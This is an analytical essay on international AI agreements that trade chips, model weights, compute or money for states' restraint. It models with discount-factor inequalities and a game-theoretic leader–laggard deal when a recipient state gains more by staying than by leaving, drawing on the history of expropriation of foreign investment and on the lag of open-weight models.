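# Sharing AI benefits with states that may later leave the agreement

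## What is shared and what a state can keep when it leaves

Several proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would have states accept limits on the AI systems they develop in return for computing power, AI models, know-how or money. The provider of these benefits may be a state, a company or an international body. The more of these benefits a recipient state can use on its own, the more it gains by joining, and the more it can keep if it later breaks the agreement or leaves.

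Suppose a mid-sized country joins such an agreement. Its government promises not to train AI models above a set size and lets inspectors in. In return it receives 1,000 AI chips, installed in a data centre inside the country, and a copy of an advanced AI model. Three years later a new government withdraws. The inspectors leave and the provider stops sending updates and spare parts, but the country still has the chips and the model.

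Compute means computing power, which for AI comes mostly from specialised chips. Developers use it for training, in which the chips process huge amounts of data and adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, until it performs well. They also use it for inference, which means running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model and train it further without permission. Most users don't have the weights, only remote access to the model. They send requests over the internet to the provider's machines, often through an application programming interface (API) that lets their own software do this automatically, and receive only the answers. If the country in the example had taken remote access instead of a copy of the weights, the provider could have ended its use of the model on the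 day the country left.

How dangerous the 1,000 chips in the abandoned data centre are depends on what the agreement forbids. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps used to measure training). The paper lists the speed of an H100, Nvidia's widely used AI chip, as 989 trillion such operations per second. At half that speed, 1,000 H100s would exceed the limit in about 23 days, which would make them an emergency under so strict an agreement. They would cost roughly $31 million at the 2025 prices the paper cites. The draft also caps further training of models that predate the treaty at 10²³ FLOP, and if the country's copy were such a model, the chips would pass that cap in under two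 and a half days. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes 10²⁶ FLOP as the emerging standard for extra government scrutiny. The chips would need more than six years to reach that level, so they would be close to irrelevant under a looser agreement that set its limit there.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) warns that a recipient could defect and "still walk away with shared assets" such as compute and weights. It calls for sharing that is "simultaneously empowering to recipient states and robust to their defection", but leaves open how to achieve both.

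If nothing were shared, a departing state would have no benefits to keep, but few states might join. Stauffacher (2026) argues in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* that most nations will reject binding rules on extreme AI risks if the countries that already have the technology seem to be keeping others from getting it. Stauffacher cites a United Nations count of 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, that belong to none of the major international initiatives on AI governance.

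### The kinds of benefit sharing

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines benefit sharing as deliberate efforts to give other countries wider and earlier access to the economic and social benefits of AI. It divides benefit sharing into three kinds, according to the stage of AI production at which the sharing happens.

- **Development resources** are the inputs: compute, data, technical talent and information about training methods. A group of states could pool computers much as European states pooled money for the physics laboratory CERN, or a provider could subsidise cloud computing and pay for training centres.
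- **Access to advanced systems** covers finished applications, APIs and models whose weights anyone may download. Subsidies and lower prices for poorer countries belong here too. In January 2025 a $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries.
- **Financial proceeds** are money from AI. Companies could pledge part of their profits above some very high threshold, governments could tax AI profits and raise foreign aid, or an international fund could hold shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends.

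Supporters of benefit sharing have different goals, which Dennis and colleagues list as economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and the foreign-policy aims of the leading states, including getting others to accept safety rules. Self-determination is the hardest of these to accommodate in an agreement that a state may leave, because a government that wants to shape its own technology will prefer chips, weights and trained engineers, which it can keep after leaving, to a subscription.

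The typology was built for a general debate about access, so its categories don't separate what a departing state would keep from what it would lose. "Access to advanced systems" includes both an API, which the provider can switch off, and model weights, which no one can take back once they are downloaded. "Development resources" includes both cloud computing time and chips in the recipient's own buildings. An agreement to share "access" would therefore settle almost nothing about what a state keeps when it leaves.

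A later definition, in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), describes a fair distribution of AI's gains "under conditions of safety". The framework combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. Technology transfer and non-proliferation can conflict because a transfer that builds real capacity may also spread a capability the agreement is meant to contain.

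### Sharing benefits and sharing power

Benefit-sharing in the narrow sense covers transfers that leave the balance of power between provider and recipient roughly unchanged, such as aid, new medicines and monitored use of a model. Power-sharing shifts that balance, for instance by giving the recipient unmonitored use of the strongest models or a real say in how the leading developers build and deploy them.

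The distinction matters because states will demand different things in return for joining. A country with no AI industry gives up little by accepting limits, so money or cheap access to AI may be enough to bring it in. A country that has to stop its own advanced programme gives up much more, and if the provider keeps sole control of the technology, that country has to rely on the provider's promise to share it. The provider may later be strong enough to break that promise without consequences, so the country will probably ask for something that makes it less dependent on the provider's goodwill.

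The line between sharing benefits and sharing power is blurred in practice, so power-sharing is better treated as a matter of degree that depends on the recipient and the time. Even financial aid, the standard example of a harmless benefit, could fund an army or a chip industry if the payment were very large and the provider could not take it back. A thousand chips would make little difference to the United States but might transform a country that has good engineers and no hardware. The provider can also adjust how much power it shares through a model by offering an older generation, capping its speed or filtering its answers.

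### What each asset leaves behind

The table compares seven things a provider might share. "Forbidden activity" means developing AI beyond the agreement's limits. The entries assume no special locks or legal arrangements.

| Asset | How far it empowers the recipient | Can the provider revoke it? | What remains after exit | Does it help with forbidden activity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Depends on the sum; buys whatever is for sale | Future payments only | Whatever the money bought | Indirectly, if someone will sell chips or expertise |
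| Remote model access | Useful services, little independence | Yes, at once | Saved outputs, and software and skills built around the model | Somewhat; the model can help with research, under the provider's eye |
| Rented compute | Can train and run its own models while the lease lasts | Yes, at once | Any model it trained and copied out | Yes, unless the provider checks the workloads |
| Chips on its own soil | Can train and run models without asking | Not without cooperation or force | The chips, until they fail or fall too far behind | Yes, directly |
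| Model weights | Can run and alter the model without asking | No, once it has a usable copy | The whole model | Yes; it can strip safeguards or train the model further |
| Know-how | Slow to build up, then lasting | No | All of it, as long as the people stay | Yes, if it concerns training methods; less if it concerns applications |
| A vote in decisions | Influence over the rules and over other members' AI | Yes, it ends with membership | What it learned in the meetings | Little directly; it may delay action against itself |

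A state that leaves the agreement keeps the least from revocable assets. But these assets also let the provider coerce the recipient by cutting off access or threatening to. Dennis and colleagues count this form of coercion among the main challenges of benefit sharing.

A state with only remote access to a model can still store its answers and use them to train a model of its own. Dennis and colleagues point out that producing good artificial training data in bulk takes a powerful system, so access to one has value even after the access ends. They also note that recipients like cash because they can spend it on AI resources or anything else. Sharing money is safer if export controls stop a departing state from spending its savings on advanced chips, which they can't do if a rival supplier is willing to sell.

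Chips are the most disputed entry. Belfield argues that they are hard to stockpile, because new generations make old ones uncompetitive within months or years, and a state that loses its supply soon can no longer compete at the frontier. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to which Scher and colleagues belong, adds that chips also break down with use. Both points are sound for a state that wants to compete with the leaders, but they matter less where an agreement bans training above a fixed number of operations, since an old chip performs as many operations as it did when it was new. Better training methods also let a state achieve more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fell threefold each year. If that continued for the three years of the example,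 a 23-day run on the old chips would produce a model as capable as one that had needed 27 times as many operations when the country joined. An agreement that also stopped progress in training methods would prevent this gain, which is one reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as hardware.

Assessing each row separately would still give the wrong answer, because the assets depend on each other. Stauffacher observes that donated hardware achieves nothing without power, connectivity and engineers. Weights and training methods are of limited use without chips. A provider that supplies chips, weights and engineering courses under separate programmes may judge each harmless and still equip a country to continue AI work on its own. The number of recipients also matters. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises the concern that spreading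 compute to many states could make it harder for them to coordinate on using it responsibly.

### Secret violation, open violation and withdrawal

A state can stop honouring an agreement in more than one way, and the shared assets play a different part each time.

A state that violates the agreement secretly remains a member and keeps receiving benefits while diverting some of them. The ability to revoke benefits doesn't help until someone notices the violation, so enforcement depends on inspection and intelligence. However, secrecy slows the violator down. If the country in the example hid a tenth of its 1,000 chips from the inspectors, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take those chips nearly eight months instead of 23 days, and the other 900 would have to appear to be in normal use throughout.

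In an open violation, the state expels the inspectors or starts the forbidden run without hiding it. Within hours, the provider can cut off whatever is revocable. After that, the two things that matter are retained value, which is what the shared assets are still worth to the state without the provider, and breakout time, which is how long the state needs to finish the forbidden activity once it starts in earnest. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for catching covert violations do not prevent overt ones. For those, they rely on export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt the project.

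Most treaties let members leave, and a state may leave for reasons unrelated to building dangerous AI. Withdrawal counts as defection only if the state then does what the agreement forbids. The other members usually get some warning, and an agreement can impose duties on the departing state. The MIRI draft, for example, requires it to help neutralise its large chip clusters over twelve months. A determined government could also prepare in secret, give proper notice, and begin a training run the agreement had barred it from doing on the day its obligations end.

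### Three proposed agreements

So far, governments have held talks and begun founding institutions. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought together all 193 member states in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). On 16 July, 29 countries including Russia and Brazil signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China presents as a means of cooperation and global governance (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). In September, the United States and China agreed to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a first meeting due by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Bargains in which a state accepts restraint in exchange for shared technology exist only as proposals, three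 of which recur in the debate.

O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposes an agreement with the United States and its democratic allies at its core, open to most states willing to accept its terms. Members would hold frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, to common safety standards at home, and would help keep high-risk systems and the chips they depend on from non-members. In return, members that would otherwise gain least from AI could choose among subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity for running them, training for their own experts, and cash. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software. Most of these benefits could be withdrawn if a state left, but it would keep the expertise it had gained and any cash already paid.

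Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which states may not export nuclear material to countries that lack international safeguards. A state would be allowed to buy large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips from abroad if a new International AI Agency found that it regulated frontier AI properly and kept track of its chips. A state that failed this test could reapply after coming into compliance. The scheme would need only a few governments to work, because the essential companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. But it would give members one of the most empowering assets in the table, and its leverage over them would come largely from their need for the next generation of chips.

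The MIRI draft is the most demanding. It is meant to halt work towards superintelligence, which it defines as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for training from 10²² FLOP, and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth of chips, would have to be in a monitored facility. Members could keep using today's AI, and the draft offers security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as further incentives. The MIRI Technical Governance Team adds technical help and cost-sharing for poorer members, while outsiders would lose access to chips and face import bans on their AI services and, if necessary, sanctions.

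Members would keep their chip clusters on their own territory under this plan, so one of them could end up in the position of the country in the example. Scher and colleagues also discuss dismantling the world's AI chips and the factories that make them. A state that broke out of the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others ample time to intervene. They chose to leave the chips running so that people could keep the safe uses of existing models. They rely on verification and the will to enforce the agreement to make up for the shorter warning time.

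## When a recipient gains more by staying than by leaving

All three proposals work only as long as members prefer staying to leaving, and a government can change its mind at any time. It will weigh the agreement's benefits and burdens against what it could get elsewhere and how much of the shared technology it would keep if it left. A single inequality combines these quantities.

### The stay-or-leave condition

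Each year, a member state gains b from the agreement and loses c because of its limits. The loss includes the AI projects the state gives up and the burden of inspections. Each year of membership is therefore worth b − c to the state.

Governments value benefits now more than benefits later. Economists express this with a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, a benefit due next year counts for 90% of the same benefit today, and one due in two years for 81%. A gain of b − c every year, starting this year and continuing indefinitely, is therefore worth (b − c) + δ(b − c) + δ²(b − c) + … = (b − c)/(1 − δ).

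A state that leaves gets its outside option instead, worth o each year and o/(1 − δ) in total. It also keeps some of the shared assets. Suppose these are worth k in the first year and lose a share d of their value every year after that. They bring k(1 − d) in the second year, and their discounted total is k/(1 − δ(1 − d)). Finally, the other members may impose a one-off penalty, P. The state does at least as well by staying if

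(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ o/(1 − δ) + k/(1 − δ(1 − d)) − P

For illustration, suppose δ = 0.9, b = 10, c = 2 and o = 3, with no penalty. Staying is worth 8/0.1, or 80. If the state would keep nothing after leaving, then leaving is worth 3/0.1, or 30, so it stays. Now suppose it would keep chips that are worth 8 in the first year and lose 30% of their value each year. The chips are worth 8/0.37, or 21.6, in total, which raises the value of leaving to 51.6, and the state still stays. But if the chips lose only 5% of their value each year, they are worth 55.2 in total. Leaving is then worth 85.2, so the state leaves.

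In that last case the provider could keep the state in with a penalty of a little over 5, or by adding about 0.5 to the yearly benefit, as long as it can withdraw the extra benefit when the state leaves. Small changes can also lead the state to leave. In the example of chips that lose 30% a year, if a new government wants its own AI programme and so puts the cost of the limits at 5 instead of 2, staying is worth only 50 and the state leaves. With the original costs and the same chips, an impatient government, with a discount factor below two thirds, would also leave, because it cares mostly about the first year or two, when the chips are worth most.

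A provider must also consider states that join intending to leave. With the slow-ageing chips, a state that joins, collects one year's benefits and then leaves gets 84.7, compared with 80 for a loyal member and 30 for a state that never joins. The generous offer therefore attracts states that plan to leave even more strongly than those that plan to stay, and the provider may be unable to tell them apart at signing.

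So far we have assumed that the provider always keeps its word. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance each year that it cuts the recipient off. If cut off, the recipient is free of the limits and has its outside option plus whatever it kept, at full first-year value. If L is the value of leaving and M is the value of membership, then M = 8 + 0.9(0.9M + 0.1L), so M = (8 + 0.09L)/0.19. The margin in the table is M − L, using rounded figures.

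| What the state keeps | Value of leaving | Membership, provider reliable | Margin | Membership, 10% yearly risk of cut-off | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 80 | 50 | 56.3 | 26.3 |
| Assets worth 8 that lose 30% a year | 51.6 | 80 | 28.4 | 66.6 | 14.9 |
| Assets worth 8 that lose 5% a year | 85.2 | 80 | −5.2 | 82.5 | −2.7 |

Kept assets add nothing to the value of membership for a state that has a reliable provider and never leaves. If the state risks being cut off, they act as insurance. In the second row, they raise the value of membership from 56.3 to 66.6, so a cautious government will ask for them before it signs. But they raise the value of leaving by about twice as much, which reduces the margin of staying over leaving from 26.3 to 14.9. A smaller shock, such as a better offer from a rival, is then enough to push the state out.

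The example is too simple because it holds the yearly benefit, b, constant whatever assets the state would keep after leaving. Chips in the recipient's own buildings probably bring more each year than remote access does, and a large enough difference would offset the added temptation to leave. In the example, assets that lose 30% of their value a year would have to raise b by about 2.2 to keep a loyal member's margin for staying over leaving unchanged, and assets that lose 5% a year would have to raise it by about 5.5. The condition also takes the provider's offer as given, but a leader trading knowledge for a laggard's restraint would adjust its offer to what it expects the laggard to do.

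### What foreign investors learned

Companies that invest abroad faced the same problem long before AI. A mining company can't move its shaft if the host government raises taxes. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) traces the standard account to Raymond Vernon's 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*. At first the company has the stronger position, because it can invest elsewhere and has skills the host country lacks, so the government offers generous terms. Once the company has built its plant, the government can use the plant as leverage, while local firms learn the business and could replace the company. The government then demands more, from higher taxes to seizure of the plant. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain.

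Seizures were common in the years around Vernon's book. *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, working paper 1990, journal article 1994) cites a count that 76 developing countries forced at least 1,535 firms to give up ownership between 1960 and 1976. It also reports no major expropriations in the decade after 1978.

Later research found that many bargains did not become obsolete, especially in manufacturing. In *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, Kobrin (1987) concluded that in industries with changing technology, the bargain shifts very slowly and the foreign company's power may even grow. Eden and colleagues explain that a company can keep a host interested with a stream of new technology. They also cite a study of carmakers in Mexico, where the government's position was strongest before the foreign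 companies entered. Power moved towards the companies once local suppliers and dealers depended on them.

AI technology changes faster than car-making technology ever did, which favours the provider because a recipient that seized today's chips would lose access to next year's. But this advantage lasts only while the technology keeps improving. If an agreement froze AI at its present level, chips and weights would become more like a copper mine, which is just as useful to a government ten years after it takes the mine over.

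Thomas and Worrall worked out what a company should do when no court can enforce its contract with a government. In their model, the company decides each period how much to invest, and the resulting output depends partly on luck. The government then either takes its agreed share or seizes the whole output. After a seizure, the company never invests there again. The contract holds only if the government's share now, plus the discounted value of what it can expect to receive later, is at least as large as the output it could seize.

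Under the best contract for the company, investment starts below the efficient level, the point at which another dollar invested would bring in just one more dollar. Investment then rises or stays level, eventually reaching the efficient level if the government is patient enough and settling below it otherwise. The government receives nothing until the period before investment reaches its highest level.

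The postponement works because a government that can borrow doesn't mind when the money arrives, as long as the discounted total is the same. As the payments come closer, the government has more to lose by breaking the contract, and the company can safely invest more. But the company can't delay too long, because if it owed more than it could still expect to earn, it would break the contract itself. The result also holds if the government dislikes risk, but not too strongly.

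Firms and governments have used versions of this. Thomas and Worrall mention "fade-in" agreements, under which ownership passed gradually to the host country. The countries of the Andean Pact, a South American trade bloc, required new foreign firms to sell 51% of their ownership over 15 to 20 years. In Canada, Imperial Oil cancelled a tar sands project in 1981 and later resumed it in six stages so it could check at each stage that the terms were still good.

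An AI provider could do something similar for the state in the example that would leave with slow-ageing chips. Suppose the provider keeps the discounted total of the yearly benefits at 100, but pays only 5 a year for five years and about 13.5 a year after that, and hands over the chips at the start of the sixth year. At first, membership is still worth 80, while leaving is worth 30 because the state has no chips to keep yet. From the sixth year, membership is worth about 115 and leaving is worth 85.2. The state therefore stays throughout.

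Postponing benefits puts the burden on the recipient, which after five years has obeyed every limit and received about a fifth of what it was promised. If it thinks there is a 10% chance each year of being cut off, it faces a 41% chance of losing access before the larger benefits begin. Postponement therefore requires the recipient to trust the provider, and distrust of the provider is often why states want their own chips and weights.

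The size of each delivery also affects the temptation to leave. In Thomas and Worrall's model, a government is most tempted to seize after a good year, when there is most to take, so the company has to promise more for the future to prevent this. Tomz and Wright (2008), who study both seizures of foreign property and defaults on debt, also find that opportunism is most tempting in booms. But desperation can tempt governments in bad times, and which motive is stronger depends on how much political leaders dislike risk. In an AI agreement, the equivalent of a good year is the week after a large shipment of new chips. A provider could reduce the temptation by sending the chips in smaller batches.

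The comparison with foreign investment fails in several ways. When a government seizes a company's output, the company loses money, and the threat to withhold later investment can make up for that loss on average across many projects. An AI agreement may exist to prevent a single training run, and cutting off future benefits can't undo a run that has already happened. If the run succeeds, the state may no longer need the benefits.

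The government in the model also has very little to keep after a seizure. In the basic version, the equipment wears out in one period and the government can't operate the project without the company. Thomas and Worrall say that letting the government run the project alone, but less efficiently, would not change the nature of their analysis. It could still change the answer in a particular case, as the difference between 51.6 and 85.2 in the example shows. Tomz and Wright point out that the gains from seizure usually last beyond the year of the seizure and depend on the type of investment. In an AI agreement, k and d represent these same two factors.

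A company notices at once when a government takes its factory, but a provider may not learn for months that a recipient is secretly using its chips for forbidden training. The model also includes only one company and one country, so a government that breaks the contract has nobody else to turn to, whereas a state that breaks an AI agreement may have several other providers.

Even the penalty P may be weaker than it looks, because a one-off penalty can deter only the first breach. In 1963 the United States suspended aid to Sri Lanka after it nationalised the petrol distribution facilities of three American companies. According to Thomas and Worrall, Sri Lanka then took over virtually all the remaining foreign petroleum marketing facilities, since it had already lost the aid.

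### Open models and rival suppliers

A state that leaves the agreement could get AI from its own industry, from freely available models or from a rival provider. Most poorer countries have no serious prospect of building their own industry. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) argues that high public debt leaves their governments little room for expensive AI industrial policies, but that they can still benefit by adopting AI made elsewhere.

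Much of that AI consists of open-weight models, whose weights are free to download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures their lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched an open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier, and the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears.

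The lag is longer for some skills and on some types of test. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its general index. For cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October 2026, found a lag of six to seven months. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the gap in offensive cyber skills was six to ten months for most of 2025, had shrunk to four to seven months by July 2026 and has stayed roughly the same since. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models eight to ten months behind on tests with private data but only four to six months behind on public ones, so public scores may understate the lag.

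A provider that mainly offers remote access to the best public model is therefore offering a lead of between three and ten months. That might be worth a lot to a country that has to defend its networks against the newest attacks. A ministry that wants to translate documents or tutor schoolchildren could probably wait. The provider could offer a longer lead by sharing unreleased models because, as Raschka notes, companies may reach a given score privately before they do so in public. But those are also the models that parties to a safety agreement would have the most reason to keep closed.

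Members and states that have left can both use open models, but a member that already has access to something better gains little from them, while a state that has just lost that access gains a lot. As open models improve, o therefore rises and b hardly changes. In the example with chips that lose 30% a year, raising o from 3 to 6 would increase the value of leaving from 51.6 to 81.6, just above the value of staying, which is 80.

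The computing capacity needed to run a model is harder to replace than the model itself. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after launching its Kimi K3 model because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Other companies can host the weights, but they need chips too. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A departing state would therefore have more trouble replacing compute than any other benefit. If the provider installs the compute on the recipient's soil, it is also one of the benefits the recipient would retain most fully after leaving. Rented compute would suit the provider better, because the recipient can't easily replace it or take it along.

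The supply of open models depends on a few companies and governments. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that Washington debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An agreement that included both the United States and China and restricted new releases would lower every other state's outside option, o. It could not take back models that people have already downloaded, so o would never fall below what those models can do.

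China is the most obvious rival provider, and the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) is the most visible institution through which it might make an offer. WAICO has grown beyond its 29 original signatories. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows standardisation in China, lists 37 members: 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, 5 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 3 in Europe. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026) reports that by November China had ratified the agreement and its Foreign Ministry was citing 38 founding members.

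It is less clear what the organisation will supply. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, lists its functions under the founding agreement. They include a platform that matches supply with demand among members, cooperation on training and skills, common technical standards, and joint work on open-source AI. None of these commits the organisation to deliver a given number of chips, a particular model or a sum of money. Members pay yearly contributions. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, and Magliveras warns that the organisation's future will be uncertain if few other states ratify it.

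For now, WAICO adds little to o by itself, though it may matter more as a place where governments arrange separate deals with Chinese companies. Magliveras finds no criteria or requirements for membership, so a state can join WAICO, unlike the safety agreements, without giving up any AI activity. A modest offer with no limits can compete with a much larger one that comes with inspections and a cap on training. The membership rules also would not stop a state from belonging to a safety agreement at the same time, so it could build up its relations with China for years before deciding whether to leave that agreement.

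### How kept assets lose value and become more dangerous

If a state leaves, the chips and weights it keeps fall behind everyone else's. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 per year since 2024. If that continued for three years, the ratio of a fixed cluster's capacity to the capacity added each quarter would fall to about a sixteenth of what it was.

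Weights lose value even faster. On current trends, a state that leaves with a copy of the best public model has perhaps three months, or six to seven months for cybersecurity, before anyone can download a model that is just as good. As long as companies keep publishing weights at this pace, a copied model is worth little beyond its first year, so d for weights is close to 1.

But better training methods also let the same chips do more every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency grows about sixfold a year, twice the historical rate that Scher and colleagues used. At that rate, a training run in three years would achieve what takes 216 times as many operations today.

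The table shows how long the same country, with 1,000 H100 chips running at half speed, would need to train a model as capable as one that took 10²⁶ operations to train when the country joined. Belfield cited 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for extra scrutiny.

| Years since joining | Efficiency grows threefold a year | Efficiency grows sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4 years | 6.4 years |
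| 1 | 2.1 years | 13 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 65 days |
| 3 | 87 days | 11 days |

These times apply only if the new methods reach the country, through published papers, hired engineers, espionage or its own research. If the leading companies kept their best methods secret, the country would get only part of the gain. It would also need data and skilled staff. Even so, a cluster that was harmless when the provider delivered it under a looser agreement could be a serious concern by the time a new government withdrew.

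Whether the ageing or the improvement matters more depends on what the agreement is for. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes two strategies. In one, the United States runs a national AI project and tries to stay ahead of every other country. In the other, countries build the means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere and eventually use them.

A regime that protects a lead depends on relative strength. Better methods help both the leader and a state that leaves with a fixed cluster, but the leader has far more chips to use them on, so the state that left falls further behind each year. The provider can therefore share fairly generously, especially hardware that is a generation old. The main risks come in the first year or two after a state leaves, and from recipients that might discover a better method themselves.

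For a regime that bans a capability, absolute strength is what matters. If a model above a certain level is dangerous in anyone's hands, it doesn't help that the leader could build a better one. The agreement would have to lower its limit on training as methods improved, and Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that treaty proposals already allow for this. One proposal would have states review the limit at least once a year, and other researchers suggest every couple of months.

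If progress continues at the sixfold rate, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 5 × 10²¹ after three years to rule out the same capability. The country's 1,000 chips could exceed the lower limit in under three hours. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored, would take about a week to reach it, compared with four years for the original limit.

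Lowering the limit can also raise c for members that stay, because chips they could use freely when they joined may then need approval or monitoring. A state that has left doesn't have to follow the new limit. A provider that tightens the rules should therefore expect the advantage of staying to shrink unless it also raises the benefits.

A successful ban would also make kept assets lose value more slowly. If nobody trains more capable models or builds faster chips, old chips lose value only through wear, and a copied model stays close to the best in the world. In the example, a fall in d from 0.3 to 0.05 made the state leave. The assets might even gain value if the state could use them for something that every other country had given up. If their value grew by 5% a year, they would be worth 145 in total, compared with 80 from staying. The provider would also have no next generation of technology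 to withhold. It would have to keep members in with benefits that don't depend on AI getting better, such as money or the computing capacity to run existing models, and with penalties large enough to make up the difference.

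## A formal model of trading knowledge for restraint

The stay-or-leave condition covers only the recipient's choice, but a provider may also prefer to stop sharing. The working paper *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models both choices together. Its title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civil nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons. In the model, a state that leads in AI shares some of its discoveries with a state that lags behind, which in return stays out of the race to the most powerful AI. No court enforces the deal, so it lasts only while both states prefer it to racing.

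### Moves, payoffs and the sharing deal

Each state has a stock of AI knowledge, counted in whole units, and the leader starts G units ahead. Every period has the same four steps:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. A state that does research makes a discovery with probability ν, which adds one unit to its stock. With probability ϕ, its research also causes a failure, such as an accident or a tool that terrorists misuse, and the failure costs both states λ.
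3. If a discovery moves the frontier of knowledge forward, there is a chance θ that it reaches transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. Neither state knows in advance how much knowledge this will take.
4. If one state has more knowledge than the other, it decides how many units to share.

Each unit of knowledge is worth α per period, forever. If only one state has a unit, it gets all of α, and if both have it, each gets α/2. The leader therefore gives up half the value of every unit it shares. The state that reaches transformative AI first gains τ in every later period, and the other loses κ. Shared units bring no new failures because the leader has already tested them.

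Without a deal, both states may race until one wins, or a state may drop out once it falls too far behind. Under the deal, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older unit of knowledge, so the gap stays at G. But after the discovery that reaches transformative AI, the leader shares nothing. If the leader ever fails to share when it should, or the laggard ever does research, cooperation ends for good and both go back to acting as they would without a deal. Game theorists call this threat a grim trigger.

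The leader gains certainty that it will win. The laggard gains a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research, and both suffer fewer failures because only one of them is experimenting.

### A worked case

Stafford and Trager illustrate the deal with a discount factor of δ = 0.95 and with ν = 0.4, θ = 0.1, α = 0.9, τ = 1 and κ = 4. They set λϕ, the average loss to each state per period from failures caused by one state's research, at 0.25.

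With these numbers, a shared unit gives each state 0.45 per period, starting next period, which is worth 0.45 × 0.95/0.05 = 8.55 today. By the same calculation, winning the race is worth 19 and losing it is worth −76.

In each period of the deal, the laggard loses 0.25 through the leader's failures. It has a 36% chance of receiving a unit and faces a 4% chance that the leader reaches transformative AI. Its expected payoff per period is −0.25 + 0.36 × 8.55 − 0.04 × 76 = −0.212. The deal has a 96% chance of surviving each period, so its total value to the laggard is −0.212/(1 − 0.95 × 0.96), or −2.4. The laggard would therefore be better off if all AI research stopped. It accepts the deal only if a race would be worse still, which depends on the gap.

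Just after a discovery, the leader can either share a unit of knowledge and continue the deal, or keep its knowledge and start a race from a gap that the discovery has widened by one unit. The table gives the values from solving the model for each gap.

| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard: deal | Laggard: race | Leader after a discovery: share | Leader after a discovery: withhold | Result |
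|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −2.4 | 1.7 | 43.9 | 40.8 | Laggard defects |
| 2 | 24% | −2.4 | −4.7 | 43.9 | 43.1 | Both cooperate |
| 3 | 17% | −2.4 | −8.2 | 43.9 | 44.4 | Leader defects |

The leader and the laggard both prefer the deal only when the gap between them is 2, and even then the leader gains less than 2% by honouring it. At a gap of 1, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up the race, and at a gap of 3 or more, the leader is safe enough to keep its discoveries to itself.

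Real governments would struggle to tell a gap of 2 from a gap of 3, because nobody knows how to count units of AI knowledge. Stafford and Trager leave this problem open, but suggest that under a real agreement the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date or disclose particular milestones on a schedule.

### When the gap is too wide or too narrow

Stafford and Trager find that a race is easier to avoid when one side is far ahead, which they call the Hopeless Laggard effect. The effect holds only if ordinary AI advances are not too valuable, meaning that α is below some threshold.

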